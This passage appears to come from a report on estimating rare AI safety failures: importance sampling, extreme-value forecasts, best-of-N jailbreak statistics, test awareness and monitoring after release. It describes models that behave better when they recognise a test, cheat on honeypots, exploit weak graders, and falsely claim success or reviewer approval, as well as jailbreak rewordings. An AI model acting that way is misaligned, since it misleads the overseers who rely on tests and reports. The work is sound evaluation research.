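Complete runs count any route to the goal as a success, so they are a useful check on milestone results. *Beyond End-to-End Success* (2026), which studies security agents, recommends using both. In one task, Gemini 2.5 Flash seemed bad at reusing something from an earlier stage, but in most cases it had never reached that stage. Step results can reveal this, while complete runs show whether the agent reaches the goal.

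### Causes that the attempts share

Multiplying the step rates also assumes that no hidden cause makes all the steps succeed together. Suppose 5% of users know a jailbreak that lets the agent succeed at every step, and the agent always fails for everyone else. If testers pick a new user for each run, every step has a success rate of 5%, and multiplying four of these gives 1 in 160,000, even though 5% of users can complete the whole task. All forty runs would still fail about 13% of the time.

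If the steps may share causes in any way, forty clean step runs provide no more evidence than forty clean complete runs, which bound the chance of completing the task in one pass at 8.8%. The much lower figure of 1 in 16,600 holds only if shared causes can be ruled out. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues point to an equivalent result for software built from several components. The statistical model also fails if the agent learns from its failures, because its chance of success then rises above the rate the testers measured.

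Milestone results can also go out of date quickly. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts. It also completed a second simulated attack in three of ten attempts, which no model had done before, including the earlier version AISI tested. Once an agent succeeds this often, ten complete runs are enough to show that it can do the task, and testers don't need to assume anything about the individual steps.

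## Estimating rare failures without waiting for them

The milestone method suits tasks that an agent must complete step by step. A single unsafe answer from a chatbot has no steps to test separately, so the obvious way to measure its frequency is repeated sampling. If each trial fails with probability p, the first failure takes 1/p trials on average, and there is a 37% chance of seeing none in that many trials. Measuring p accurately takes even longer. After n trials, the typical relative error in the observed rate is about 1/√(np), so reducing it to 10% requires about 100 failures, or 100/p trials. For a failure rate of one in a billion, that is 100 billion trials (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026, *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*).

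Researchers have tried two ways to estimate how often rare failures happen without waiting for them. Importance sampling draws answers from an altered model that fails more often, then corrects for the alteration. Extrapolation measures failures common enough to study and uses their pattern to forecast the rarer ones.

### Rare answers and rare questions

A failure can be rare because the model seldom gives an unsafe answer to a particular prompt, or because few users send a prompt that causes one. Let Q(c) be the probability that prompt c gets an unsafe answer. The overall failure rate p is the average of Q(c) over the prompts that users send. Sending one prompt repeatedly measures only that prompt's Q(c).

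Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, studied how a model's answers to the same request vary. They sent five models the 313 harmful requests in StrongREJECT, without jailbreaks, and sampled 10,000 answers to each. For comparison, they took one answer in which the model always chose the most likely next token.

| Model | Requests with an unsafe answer, one answer each | Requests with at least one unsafe answer in 10,000 |
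|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

An automated grader scored the answers, and its false alarms add up over 10,000 attempts, so some requests may be in the last column only because of them. Olmo's low figure means false alarms were rare on its answers, but the grader may do worse on other models.

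### Reweighting answers from an altered model

A language model assigns a probability to each token it could write next, and multiplying these gives the probability of a whole answer. Testers who can run both the original and the altered model can therefore compute a weight for each sampled answer:

w = (probability under the original model)/(probability under the altered model).

They draw N answers from the altered model, set h to 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, and average the products:

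estimate of Q(c) = (w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_N h_N)/N.

If the altered model fails much more often than the original, each failure gets a small weight. Over many repetitions, the estimates average out to the true value, as long as the altered model can produce every failure the original can.

Imagine a model that can fail on a certain prompt in only two ways, by giving unsafe answer A or unsafe answer B.

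| | Answer A | Answer B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1 in 100,000 | 9 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Good altered model | 5% | 45% | 50% |
| Poor altered model | 50% | 1 in a million | 50% |

In 100 samples, the good altered model produces about 50 failures. Each failure has a weight of 0.0002, so the estimated failure rate is 50 × 0.0002/100, or 1 in 10,000, which matches the true rate. The estimate's typical error is about 10%. Plain sampling would need a million trials for the same precision.

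The poor altered model also produces about 50 failures in 100 samples, nearly all of them answer A. Each A has a weight of 0.00002, so the estimate is 1 in 100,000, ten times too low. Answer B appears in only about one test in 10,000. When it does, its weight of 90 raises the estimate to about 90%. The average over all possible tests is still correct, but almost every test gives the same low figure.

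Yang and colleagues derive a formula that covers both cases. If the altered model fails with probability r, the variance of the estimate, divided by the square of the true value, is

(1 − r + D)/(rN).

D is zero when the altered model makes every failure more likely by the same factor, and grows as those factors become more uneven. Plain sampling has D = 0 but a tiny r. For the poor altered model, r is 50% and D is about 405,000, which makes its variance 81 times that of plain sampling. To reduce the variance, an altered model therefore has to fail more often than the original but in the same ways, and in roughly the same proportions.

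### Steering a model towards unsafe answers

Angell and colleagues steer a model by taking the average difference between its internal activations on safe and unsafe examples and adding a multiple of that difference while the model writes. Stronger steering produces more failures but also takes the model further from the original, so they limit the distortion in two ways. They can mix the steered model's token probabilities with the original's, which keeps every answer possible, or let the steered model write only the first few tokens and the original write the rest. They set the steering strength, the mixture and the switching point with an automated search on 10% of the requests, then use the same altered model for all the requests.

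In a check of the method, most estimates from 1,000 steered samples agreed closely with the results of 10,000 plain samples. Across tests of harmful answers, flattery and made-up facts, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling, and 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability near 1 in 10,000.

The check can't cover rates much lower than that. The lowest nonzero result from 10,000 plain samples is one failure, which has an exact 95% interval from about 1 in 400,000 to 1 in 1,800. Angell and colleagues left out requests on which plain sampling found no failures, but testers most need another method for those requests. For one such request, they estimate that Phi-4 gives an unsafe answer five times in a trillion. If the true rate were 1 in 100,000, the plain test would still have had a 90% chance of finding no failures.

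They also had another model, Grok-3, reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective as attacks. Phi-4's estimated chance of an unsafe answer to a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes rose from about 1 in a million to 19% with the worst rewording. Plain sampling confirmed that the rewordings with the highest estimates produced unsafe answers more often. A precise estimate for one prompt can therefore be a very poor guide to the risk from the same question worded differently.

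### Retraining a model to reach one in a billion

Steering requires examples of the failure, which may be hard to get if the failure is extremely rare. Yang and colleagues instead retrain the model, using a training signal that rewards movement towards the failure before any failure has occurred. If the failure is an agent deleting important data, for example, the signal could reward any delete command, including those the system would block. Their method, Iterative Unalignment, uses a penalty to keep the retrained model close to the original and strengthens the penalty when the weights become too uneven.

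They tested it on 319 events with two small models, GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2. In most of the events, a particular token appeared within the next 10 to 50 tokens, and the rarest events had probabilities of about one in a billion. The events are harmless, but their true probabilities are easy to find. The model gives the probability of the chosen token at each point in an ordinary sample, so even a sample in which the token never appears helps to estimate how likely it is. With about a million samples, the researchers could measure a probability of 4 in a billion to within about 0.7%.

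For GPT-2 events with probabilities between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million, in texts of 50 tokens, the retrained models needed about 1,100 samples for 95% of their estimates to be within a factor of ten of the truth. Plain sampling needed about 92 million. Training takes a lot of compute, but even with that included, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling for events in this range.

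The gains were smaller for events that can happen in several ways. When three words had to appear in any order, the method was 11 times as efficient as plain sampling for the rarest event, which had a probability of about 4 in a million. For three words in a fixed order, the method was as efficient as plain sampling at a probability of about 3 in 100,000. With more common words and a probability of 0.26%, plain sampling was about 60 times as efficient. A real safety failure can usually take many forms, so the results for several words are probably a better guide than the headline figure.

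Long answers are another difficulty, because the weight is a product over all the tokens. If the two models' probabilities for each token typically differ by 10%, independently of the other tokens, the weight of a 1,000-token answer typically varies by a factor of about 20 in either direction. For an agent transcript of 100,000 tokens, the factor is about ten trillion. Angell and colleagues tested only single answers from models that do not reason first, and Yang and colleagues stopped at 50 tokens.

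### Looking for failures that the altered model misses

A common diagnostic is the effective sample size, which here means the number of equally weighted samples that would be about as informative as the observed ones:

(sum of the weights)²/(sum of the squared weights).

Yang and colleagues use the effective sample size to adjust their training penalty, but warn that it does not guarantee that the altered model covers every failure. In the example with two unsafe answers, the poor altered model's 50 failures all have the same weight, so their effective sample size is 50, the maximum for 50 failures, even though the estimate misses 90% of the risk.

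The training signal can cause this problem by rewarding only some forms of the failure. Yang and colleagues trained a model to produce the word "connect", then used it to estimate the probability that either "connect" or another word would appear. The error grew as they added more words that the training signal did not reward. They also tried a rival method, which searches for the event by repeatedly rewriting the ends of sampled texts. For three events with probabilities between about 1 in 600,000 and 1 in 70 million, it found no occurrences and so gave estimates of zero.

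They mainly checked their estimates against known probabilities, which testers won't have for a real safety failure. Testers can still compute a weight for any unsafe answer that red-teamers have obtained from the original model. A very large weight means the altered model rarely produces that answer, so the estimate is probably too low. Like any positive control, this check covers only failures already found.

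### Forecasting the worst query

Importance sampling gives Q(c) for one prompt, but a deployed model may receive millions of different prompts. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate Q(c) for each of a few hundred or thousand queries and forecast how high it will be for the worst query in a much larger set. If n queries get one answer each, the chance of at least one unsafe answer is

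1 − (1 − Q(c₁)) × (1 − Q(c₂)) × … × (1 − Q(cₙ)).

The queries with the highest Q(c) often contribute most of this risk. Extreme-value theory describes how the largest values in a sample grow with its size. Under fairly general conditions, the upper tail of a distribution approaches one of three standard shapes. Jones and colleagues convert each probability to the score −ln(−ln Q(c)) and assume that the upper tail of these scores follows one of those shapes, the Gumbel distribution. The highest score among n queries then rises linearly with ln n. They fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to larger n.

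Each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −ln Q by the same factor, which is 0.75 in the made-up example below.

| Number of queries | Chance that the worst one gets an unsafe answer | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in a million | Measured |
| 10,000 | 1 in 32,000 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 2,400 | Forecast |
| 1 million | 1 in 340 | Forecast |

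Small changes in the test can have a large effect on the forecast. If the measured figure for 1,000 queries were about three times higher, the forecast for 100,000 queries would be six times higher.

To test the method, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 of these to forecast the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000 others. In most experiments, the "unsafe answer" was one specific sentence of instructions, because computing its probability takes only one pass through the model.

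The extreme-value forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, but their average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of 50. If both figures describe the same forecasts, the other 28% were wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. A simpler method, which fitted a normal curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. Its forecasts were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the extreme-value method, which therefore erred more often on the side of caution.

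A smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku was closer to real use. It counted an answer as a success if it contained a keyword from the instructions, and estimated each query's probability of success from 100 to 500 sampled answers. The average error was 0.17 orders of magnitude, but the probabilities were also higher, which leaves less room for large errors. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

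All these forecasts assume that the test queries and later queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues didn't test attackers who adapt to the model, or deployments more than about a thousand times larger than the test. They also gave no margin of error for individual forecasts. If one query in a million contains a trigger that makes the model behave completely differently, the ten worst queries out of 1,000 probably won't reveal it. The forecast also depends on good estimates of Q(c), which importance sampling could provide with less compute than repeated sampling.

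### More attempts at the same request

An attacker can also send the same request again and again. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, forecast the share of requests that an attacker will have broken after N attempts at each. They assume that the chance of success per attempt varies between requests according to a beta distribution with parameters a and b, the same kind of model that Kaur recommends for clustered prompts. For large N, the share of requests still unbroken is then proportional to N⁻ᵃ. If testers have made n attempts at each request, the forecast is

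share broken after N attempts = 1 − (share unbroken after n attempts) × (n/N)ᵃ.

If an attack has broken 60% of requests after 100 attempts and a is 0.4, it should break about 84% after 1,000. The unbroken share falls more slowly when a is smaller, although the paper mistakenly states the opposite in one place.

Feng and colleagues tested the forecast on 159 HarmBench requests, using three attacks, two models and two automated graders. From 100 attempts per request, they predicted the share of requests for which at least one of 1,000 attempts would succeed, with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. A simpler calculation takes each request's observed success rate as its true rate, and so assumes that a request with no successes in the first 100 attempts will never have one. It was off by 12.04 points. The team's forecasts were still too low in nine of the 12 combinations of attack,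 model and grader, by as much as six points.

The number of attempts can change which attack looks more dangerous. Against GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that adds a machine-written suffix to the request succeeded more often on the first attempt than one that randomly changes letters and capitalization. After 15 attempts, the random changes had the higher success rate, and after 1,000 they had succeeded on 93% of requests, compared with 75% for the suffixes.

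These defences were weak, with at least 72% of requests broken after 1,000 attempts in every combination. The method is of little use when no attempt has succeeded on any request, because the best-fitting curve then predicts no successes at any N. The paper's confidence interval for the forecast is also too narrow, because it doesn't include the uncertainty in the share of requests already broken.

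### Scoring an estimator when the truth is tiny

Comparing estimation methods requires a way to score their estimates. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, criticise how earlier work did this scoring. Common scoring rules that use the logarithm or reciprocal of the estimate don't work when the estimate is zero, which is a frequent result for very rare failures. Earlier researchers avoided this problem by adjusting each method's estimates before scoring them, but the adjustment used the true probabilities, which are unknown in practice.

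Squared relative error can be calculated when an estimate is zero, but it favors such estimates. An estimate ten times too high has a relative error of 9, which squares to 81, while an estimate of zero has a relative error of −1, which squares to 1. An estimator that always returned zero would therefore have 1/81 the squared error of one that was always ten times too high. Yang and colleagues found the largest improvement in squared error for the event with their worst estimates, most of which were far too low.

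Parulekar and Liu propose a loss that stays finite at zero and lets the user choose how much worse an underestimate is. It adds up the distance from the true probability over every value t between the truth and the estimate, and weights each value by 1/(t + e)ᵍ. The small constant e keeps the loss finite, and the exponent g sets the balance. If e is small enough to ignore, errors of a factor of ten compare as follows:

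| Exponent g | Which error costs more |
|---|---|
| 0 (squared error) | The overestimate, by a factor of 100 |
| 1.5 | Neither |
| 2 | The underestimate, by a factor of 4.8 |

They applied the loss to estimates of how often random inputs make a small model choose a particular next token. The models had one, two or four layers, and the true probabilities ranged from 1 in a billion to 1 in 100,000. Parulekar and Liu's method works on the model's internal activations, moving towards the rare event through a series of easier levels. It multiplies the chances of getting from each level to the next, much as the milestone method does for agent tasks. An older method recombines parts of the activations as if they were independent, and tends to overestimate the probabilities of the rarest events.

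With g = 1.5, the new method won on two of the three models and roughly tied on the third. With g = 2, the older method won because it avoided the heavier penalty by overestimating. Researchers who choose the loss after seeing the estimates can therefore choose which method wins. Methods that searched directly for inputs often found none that caused the event, so they returned an estimate of zero.

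The reference probabilities in such tests are uncertain too. Parulekar and Liu's benchmark is based on about 4.3 billion random samples, in which an event with a probability of one in a billion occurs about four times. Its estimate for such an event has a typical error of 48%, so part of a method's apparent error on the rarest events comes from the benchmark.

### Estimates and upper bounds

| Method | Variation it covers | Access it needs | What it gives |
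|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | Answers, prompts or both | Running the model | Upper bound |
| Steering (Angell and colleagues) | Answers to a fixed prompt | Model weights and examples of failures | Estimate |
| Retraining (Yang and colleagues) | Answers to a fixed prompt | Model weights and a training signal | Estimate |
| Extreme-value forecast (Jones and colleagues) | Prompts, given Q(c) for each test prompt | Many answers per prompt, or token probabilities | Forecast |
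| Repeated-attempt forecast (Feng and colleagues) | Repeated attempts, over a set of requests | Running the model | Forecast with an interval |
| Activation search (Parulekar and Liu) | Inputs, with the most likely token as output | Internal activations | Estimate |
| Tree search (Nazeri and colleagues) | Answers to a fixed prompt | Internal activations and token probabilities | Lower bound |

An outside tester who can only send prompts to a model can use plain sampling and the two forecasting methods, but not the other methods without modification.

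Nazeri and colleagues object that earlier methods for rare failures give estimates without a guarantee. Their tree search explores possible answers token by token, starting with the most promising branches, and adds up the probabilities of the unsafe answers it finds. This total can never exceed the true failure probability, even if the search is poor. For one request about explosives, sent to a small Llama model, the search gave a lower bound of about 4 in 10 million. Plain sampling with the same budget gave a 95% upper bound of 5.2%. The lower bound proves that the model can fail, but the upper bound still comes from plain sampling because unexplored branches could also contain unsafe answers.

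Importance sampling could give a much lower upper bound if testers could prove that the altered model makes every failure more likely by at least a known factor. With a factor of 1,000, the bound after N clean trials of the altered model would be 3/(1,000N), so 3,000 clean trials would bound the original model's failure rate at one in a million. In the example with two unsafe answers, the good altered model makes both 5,000 times as likely. The poor one makes answer A 50,000 times as likely and answer B 90 times less likely, and testers who had seen only answer A would have no way to tell that B had become less likely. Neither steering nor retraining comes with a proof that every failure becomes more likely by some minimum factor. Testers who need a guaranteed bound can still split their samples between the two models. If they draw half of N samples from the original model and all of those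 are clean, the upper bound is about 6/N, regardless of which failures the altered model's samples missed.

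## Errors that more trials do not remove

An upper bound on the failure rate from clean trials applies only to the prompts and conditions sampled. Users may send other prompts, and a model may behave better in a test than in use because it recognises the test. Both problems cause bias, which more trials do not reduce. Extra trials bring the observed failure rate closer to the true rate in the test, which may be far from the rate in use.

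### The share of use that the tests leave out

Let c be the share of real use that the tests represent. Let p₁ be the failure rate in that share and p₂ the failure rate in the rest. The rate over all use is

p = c × p₁ + (1 − c) × p₂.

Suppose the tests represent 99% of use, and 2,995 trials without a failure bound p₁, the failure rate on that share, at 0.1%. If the testers know nothing about the other 1%, they have to allow for the model failing there every time. The bound over all use is then 0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 100%, or about 1.1%.

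| Clean trials on the 99% | Bound for the 99% | Bound for all use |
|---|---|---|
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 1.10% |
| 29,956 | 0.01% | 1.01% |
| 299,572 | 0.001% | 1.00% |

A hundred times as many trials lower the overall bound by only 9%. A few hundred trials on the missing 1% help far more. With 3,688 clean trials on the 99% and 368 on the rest, the testers can be 95% confident that p₁ is below 0.1% and p₂ is below 1%, which puts the overall rate below 0.11%. (The two bounds share the 5% allowance for error equally.)

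A developer who knows nothing about the untested share of use can't support a target of 1 in 100,000 unless the tests represent more than 99.999% of use. That is hard to establish for a product that people use in dozens of languages, often for tasks its developer never thought of. The formula also treats the shares as fixed, although attackers choose their prompts. An attacker who finds a weakness in the untested 1% will send only prompts of that kind and succeed at the rate p₂ or higher.

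Tests can also include every kind of use but in the wrong proportions. If no kind of use is more than 20 times as common in real use as in the test, the failure rate in real use is at most 20 times the rate in the test, so an upper bound of 0.1% becomes 2%. Kaur describes the extreme case, in which a model fails only on a kind of request that is almost absent from the test but makes up almost all of real use. A test with no failures then places no limit on the failure rate in real use. Any claim about real use therefore needs an assumption about how the test prompts relate to the real ones.

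### Two test sets compared with real queries

Kaur checked how closely AdvBench and HarmBench resemble ordinary use by comparing them with 9,089 queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. Kaur measured similarity first by the words two prompts share, then by a small language model's numerical summaries of their meaning. Prompts within the test sets had an average similarity of 0.18 on the first measure and 0.19 on the second. Between test prompts and real queries, the averages were 0.057 and 0.055, less than a third as high.

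This shows that the two sets are a poor sample of ordinary use, though they were never meant to represent it. Prompts on a single theme will nearly always resemble each other more than they resemble a random selection of what people ask, so even a perfect sample of real attacks might well give the same result. Kaur acknowledges that the comparison does not measure how close the test prompts are to the requests of real attackers, who matter most for catastrophic harm. Measuring that would take a large collection of real attacks. Kaur knows of no public one and considers building it more important than enlarging the existing test sets.

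Kaur also argues that AdvBench and HarmBench cover a narrow, partly overlapping range of attacks, so agreement between them adds little evidence. The evidence for the overlap is mixed, because on two other measures the two benchmarks are about as far from each other as from the real queries.

Similarity between prompts is an indirect guide to failure rates, because two prompts can be close in meaning but have very different chances of an unsafe answer. Kaur notes from published attacks that a model may refuse a request in its usual wording but answer it when it is phrased in the past tense, translated into another language or made part of a role play.

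### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. Let r be the share of trials in which the model recognises the test, and let b be its failure rate in those trials divided by its rate in the others. If the model fails at rate p when it does not suspect a test, the expected rate in the test is

p × [(1 − r) + r × b].

A model that fails 1% of the time in use, but recognises 99% of its tests and never fails those, would fail 0.01% of its tests. The table shows the 95% interval that testers would report if they saw the expected number of failures.

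| Trials | Failures | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.0003% to 0.056% |
| 100,000 | 10 | 0.005% to 0.018% |
| 1 million | 100 | 0.008% to 0.012% |

Chance makes the observed failure rate too high in some samples and too low in others, so its effect shrinks as the sample grows. When a model recognizes that it is being tested, it is less likely to fail, and no opposite error offsets this. More trials therefore narrow the confidence interval around 0.01%, and even the shortest test gives an upper limit far below the true rate of 1%.

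A clean result can also mislead if the model recognises that it is being tested. After 3,000 trials with no failures, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.1% on the failure rate. But if the model recognised 99% of the trials as tests and would have behaved well in those whatever its real failure rate, only about 30 trials were informative, and they support a bound of only 9.5%. Positive controls don't necessarily correct for this. Kaur points out that if the tested model recognises the procedure and changes its behaviour, a success rate measured on a control overstates how well the procedure works on that model.

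### How often models recognise tests

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to tell 413 transcripts of tests from 333 of real use. Each model's score is the probability that it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would give 0.5. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and for Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, the newest model scored higher than the company's other models. The results depend on how the question is asked, since a question that works well for one model can be nearly useless for another, and on which model produced the real transcripts. All the models rated conversations with Claude as more natural than those with GPT or Gemini models.

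Williams, Sheahan and colleagues ran a larger comparison at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. GPT-5.2 produced transcripts in tests and in real use, and separate copies of the model classified each one. They used another monitor to look for "metagaming", which is reasoning about how someone will grade or oversee the model's work.

| Source of transcripts | Classified as a test | Metagaming |
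|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.4% | 0.12% |
| Tests for scheming (covertly pursuing other goals) | 99.99% | 62% |
| Tests for reward hacking (gaming the scoring) | 100% | 76% |
| AIME, a public mathematics test | 99.9% | 1.5% |
| MonorepoBench, a private coding test | 99.5% | 17% |

The classifier mostly relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. Many of its mistakes on real conversations involved users who were informally testing the model or asking for help with school assignments.

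Both studies measured whether a model can recognise a test when asked, but a model may not consider the question during the test itself. Anthropic looks for evidence that it does in the model's internal activity. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) summarises the method from the company's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge model then scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the internal evidence connects awareness of the test to a specific choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

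Awareness appears to have affected what Mythos 5.2 did in 43% of the audit. But as cheema objects, Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether the effect made the model look safer or less safe, or by how much. Without that estimate, a reader can't use the 43% to correct a failure rate.

### Whether awareness changes behaviour

In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn describes how Anthropic suppressed features inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 associated with fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned being in a test less often and misbehaved more. This suggests that awareness of being tested had been preventing some misbehaviour, although suppressing the features may also have had other effects.

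A simpler experiment is to tell the model that it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task built to tempt them into cheating (a honeypot), and sometimes added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but cut that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. The result comes from one task and a few days' work, and peralice calls it very tentative.

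Honeypots may be recognisable even without such a line. Across peralice's whole set of honeypots, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30%. But Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary coding benchmark with a flaw in its scoring. From runs like this, peralice judges that Fable 5.2 lies, overclaims and exploits weak graders about as often as Opus 5.5. If so, its low honeypot rate is misleading.

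Other studies have found little effect, or an effect in the opposite direction. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models' remarks about being tested had little effect on their behaviour. It also cites Nayan and colleagues, who found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities, so a model can be good at one and bad at the other.

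Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six did worse in OpenAI's safety tests than in comparable real use, so the tests made them look less safe than they were. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong purpose for the test. Telling a model that it was in a test had no significant effect, but telling it the correct purpose substantially raised its success rate, and telling it a wrong purpose lowered the rate.

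A model that thinks a test measures persistence may push past a warning that it would have obeyed in real work. Li and colleagues mention that awareness can also make a model look worse if it misbehaves because it knows that actions in a simulation have no consequences. Testers therefore can't assume that b is below 1, or apply the same correction to every model and test. The change between Fable 5.1 and 5.2 also suggests that older findings of little effect may not hold for newer models. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that at least one outside evaluator has declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model so often said that it was being tested.

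### When attack success rates are comparable

Bias distorts a comparison of two models more when it affects them unequally, as it did in peralice's honeypot. Fable 5.2 cheated 60% as often as Fable 5.1 without the added line, but only 13% as often with it. A large sample would make either figure precise, but testers who saw only the 13% figure would still greatly overestimate the improvement.

Chouldechova and colleagues set out more generally when two attack success rates are comparable, treating each rate as an estimate of an underlying probability. Their first requirement, conceptual coherence, is that the two probabilities are worth comparing. They give the analogy of a medical study that compares two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one, which would be unfair with any number of patients. The comparison between the attack that had 392 attempts at each prompt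 and the rival that had one fails this requirement.

An experiment by Chouldechova and colleagues shows how much extra attempts can contribute. An earlier study had compared 17 jailbreaks, each with about 50 attempts per prompt, with a baseline of one attempt at the unmodified prompt. On Llama 2 7B, the best jailbreak succeeded on 88% of prompts. Chouldechova and colleagues sent each unmodified prompt 50 times at a high temperature and got a harmful answer at least once for 83% of them. Most of the jailbreak's apparent advantage over the baseline may therefore have come from the extra attempts, though the remaining five-point gap is uncertain because the two studies' graders were not identical.

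The second requirement is measurement validity, meaning that each success rate accurately measures the probability it is meant to estimate. The same earlier study used 160 prompts that were supposed to break AI companies' usage policies. It reported that attacks in the "political activities" category succeeded more than 80% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, despite OpenAI's ban on such uses. Chouldechova and colleagues read the ten prompts in that category and found one clear violation of OpenAI's policy, seven borderline cases and two that were clearly allowed. If a model refused only the clear violation, the attacks would still be scored as 90% successful. Testing ten thousand more prompts of the same kind would make that estimate more precise but would not correct the error.

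The grader also has to make errors at about the same rate on both systems. Chouldechova and colleagues do not apply these requirements to red-teaming that only looks for examples of failure.

### Tests drawn from real traffic

One way to address the coverage problem is to take test prompts from real use. Williams and colleagues start with conversations that users had with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next reply. A grader model counts the misbehaviour, and the resulting rate is a forecast of how often the new model will misbehave after release. OpenAI can then check the forecast against what happens.

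This largely removes the clues that a conversation is a test. GPT-5.2 classified 5.12% of these simulated conversations as tests, compared with 5.38% of real ones. The forecasts were also better than those from OpenAI's usual test prompts, which it selects because they made earlier models misbehave. In the 13 cases where the rate of a kind of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12, and the usual prompts did so in 7.

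The forecast rates were less reliable. Most were within a factor of two to five of the real rates, but Williams and colleagues predicted that GPT-5.4 would pretend to search the web while using its browser as a calculator in 1.7 of every 100,000 responses, and the real figure was 35.2. Chance would almost never cause a gap that large in a sample of 100,000. They trace most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, which better simulation would help correct but a larger sample would not. In a preregistered test, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better on average than assuming that each rate would be the same as the previous model's.

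Agents are harder to simulate because their tools read and change files and services outside the conversation. The team gave another model access to the original session and a copy of the code, and had it make up the tools' responses. When a checking model had to pick the real session from a pair, it chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, so it could no longer tell them apart.

Even perfect simulation covers only the traffic it starts from. The main study left out business accounts, conversations with attached files and requests from other companies' software, so the coverage formula applies to its results too. Old conversations also can't show what users or attackers will try once a model has new abilities. Rare failures remain just as hard to find. In an example from Williams and colleagues, a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance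 of appearing in a simulation of one million.

OpenAI acknowledges that outside evaluators generally have no access to private conversations. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated their forecasts with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The typical error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, which is still small enough to distinguish common from rare misbehaviour.

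### Held-out tests and monitoring after release

Public tests are also weak because models and developers can learn the answers. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports cases in which the model recognised a public test of web research and decrypted its answers. A safety test can fail in a similar way if a developer trains a model to refuse the exact prompts on a public list. Kaur recommends that independent bodies keep test sets under controlled access. Kaur also wants testers to report success rates for new kinds of attack as well as known ones, because a large gap would show that the model has learned to refuse particular wordings.

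Keeping a test private does not make it realistic. GPT-5.2 classified 98.9% of its transcripts from one private OpenAI test and 99.5% from another as tests, about the same rate as for the public tests. A private test also has the same gaps in coverage as a public one if its designers imagine the same kinds of use.

Monitoring after release avoids most of these problems because it observes real use, including uses that nobody foresaw. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real coding sessions for the research organisation Transluce. In about 2% of them, an agent seriously misrepresented its success, and in about 2% it seriously evaded monitoring, for example by falsely claiming that a reviewing agent had approved its work. With that many sessions, the sampling error in each rate is only about 0.3 percentage points either way. But the sessions came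 from one public dataset and Transluce's own work, so the rates may differ for other users.

Failures found in use can become new tests. After incidents with a model built for long tasks, OpenAI paused internal use of the model and turned the failures into adversarial tests. It found that improving on those tests led to safer behaviour in real use. Such tests fill gaps in coverage only after something has gone wrong. If a product has 10 million conversations a day, a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations will happen about once a day. Monitoring may catch it, but possibly only after it has done harm. Monitoring therefore can't replace evidence from before release for a failure that a developer could not tolerate even once.

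Monitoring also lets developers measure the bias in their tests, by comparing a model's failure rate in tests with its rate in use. Hsu and Arnesen report that OpenAI is starting to track this gap. A developer could use one model's gap to correct the next model's test results, but only if the gap stays about the same. In peralice's experiment, a correction based on Fable 5.1 would have adjusted Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 7% to 7.5%, but its rate without the added line was 34%.

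## Planning, stopping and reporting a campaign

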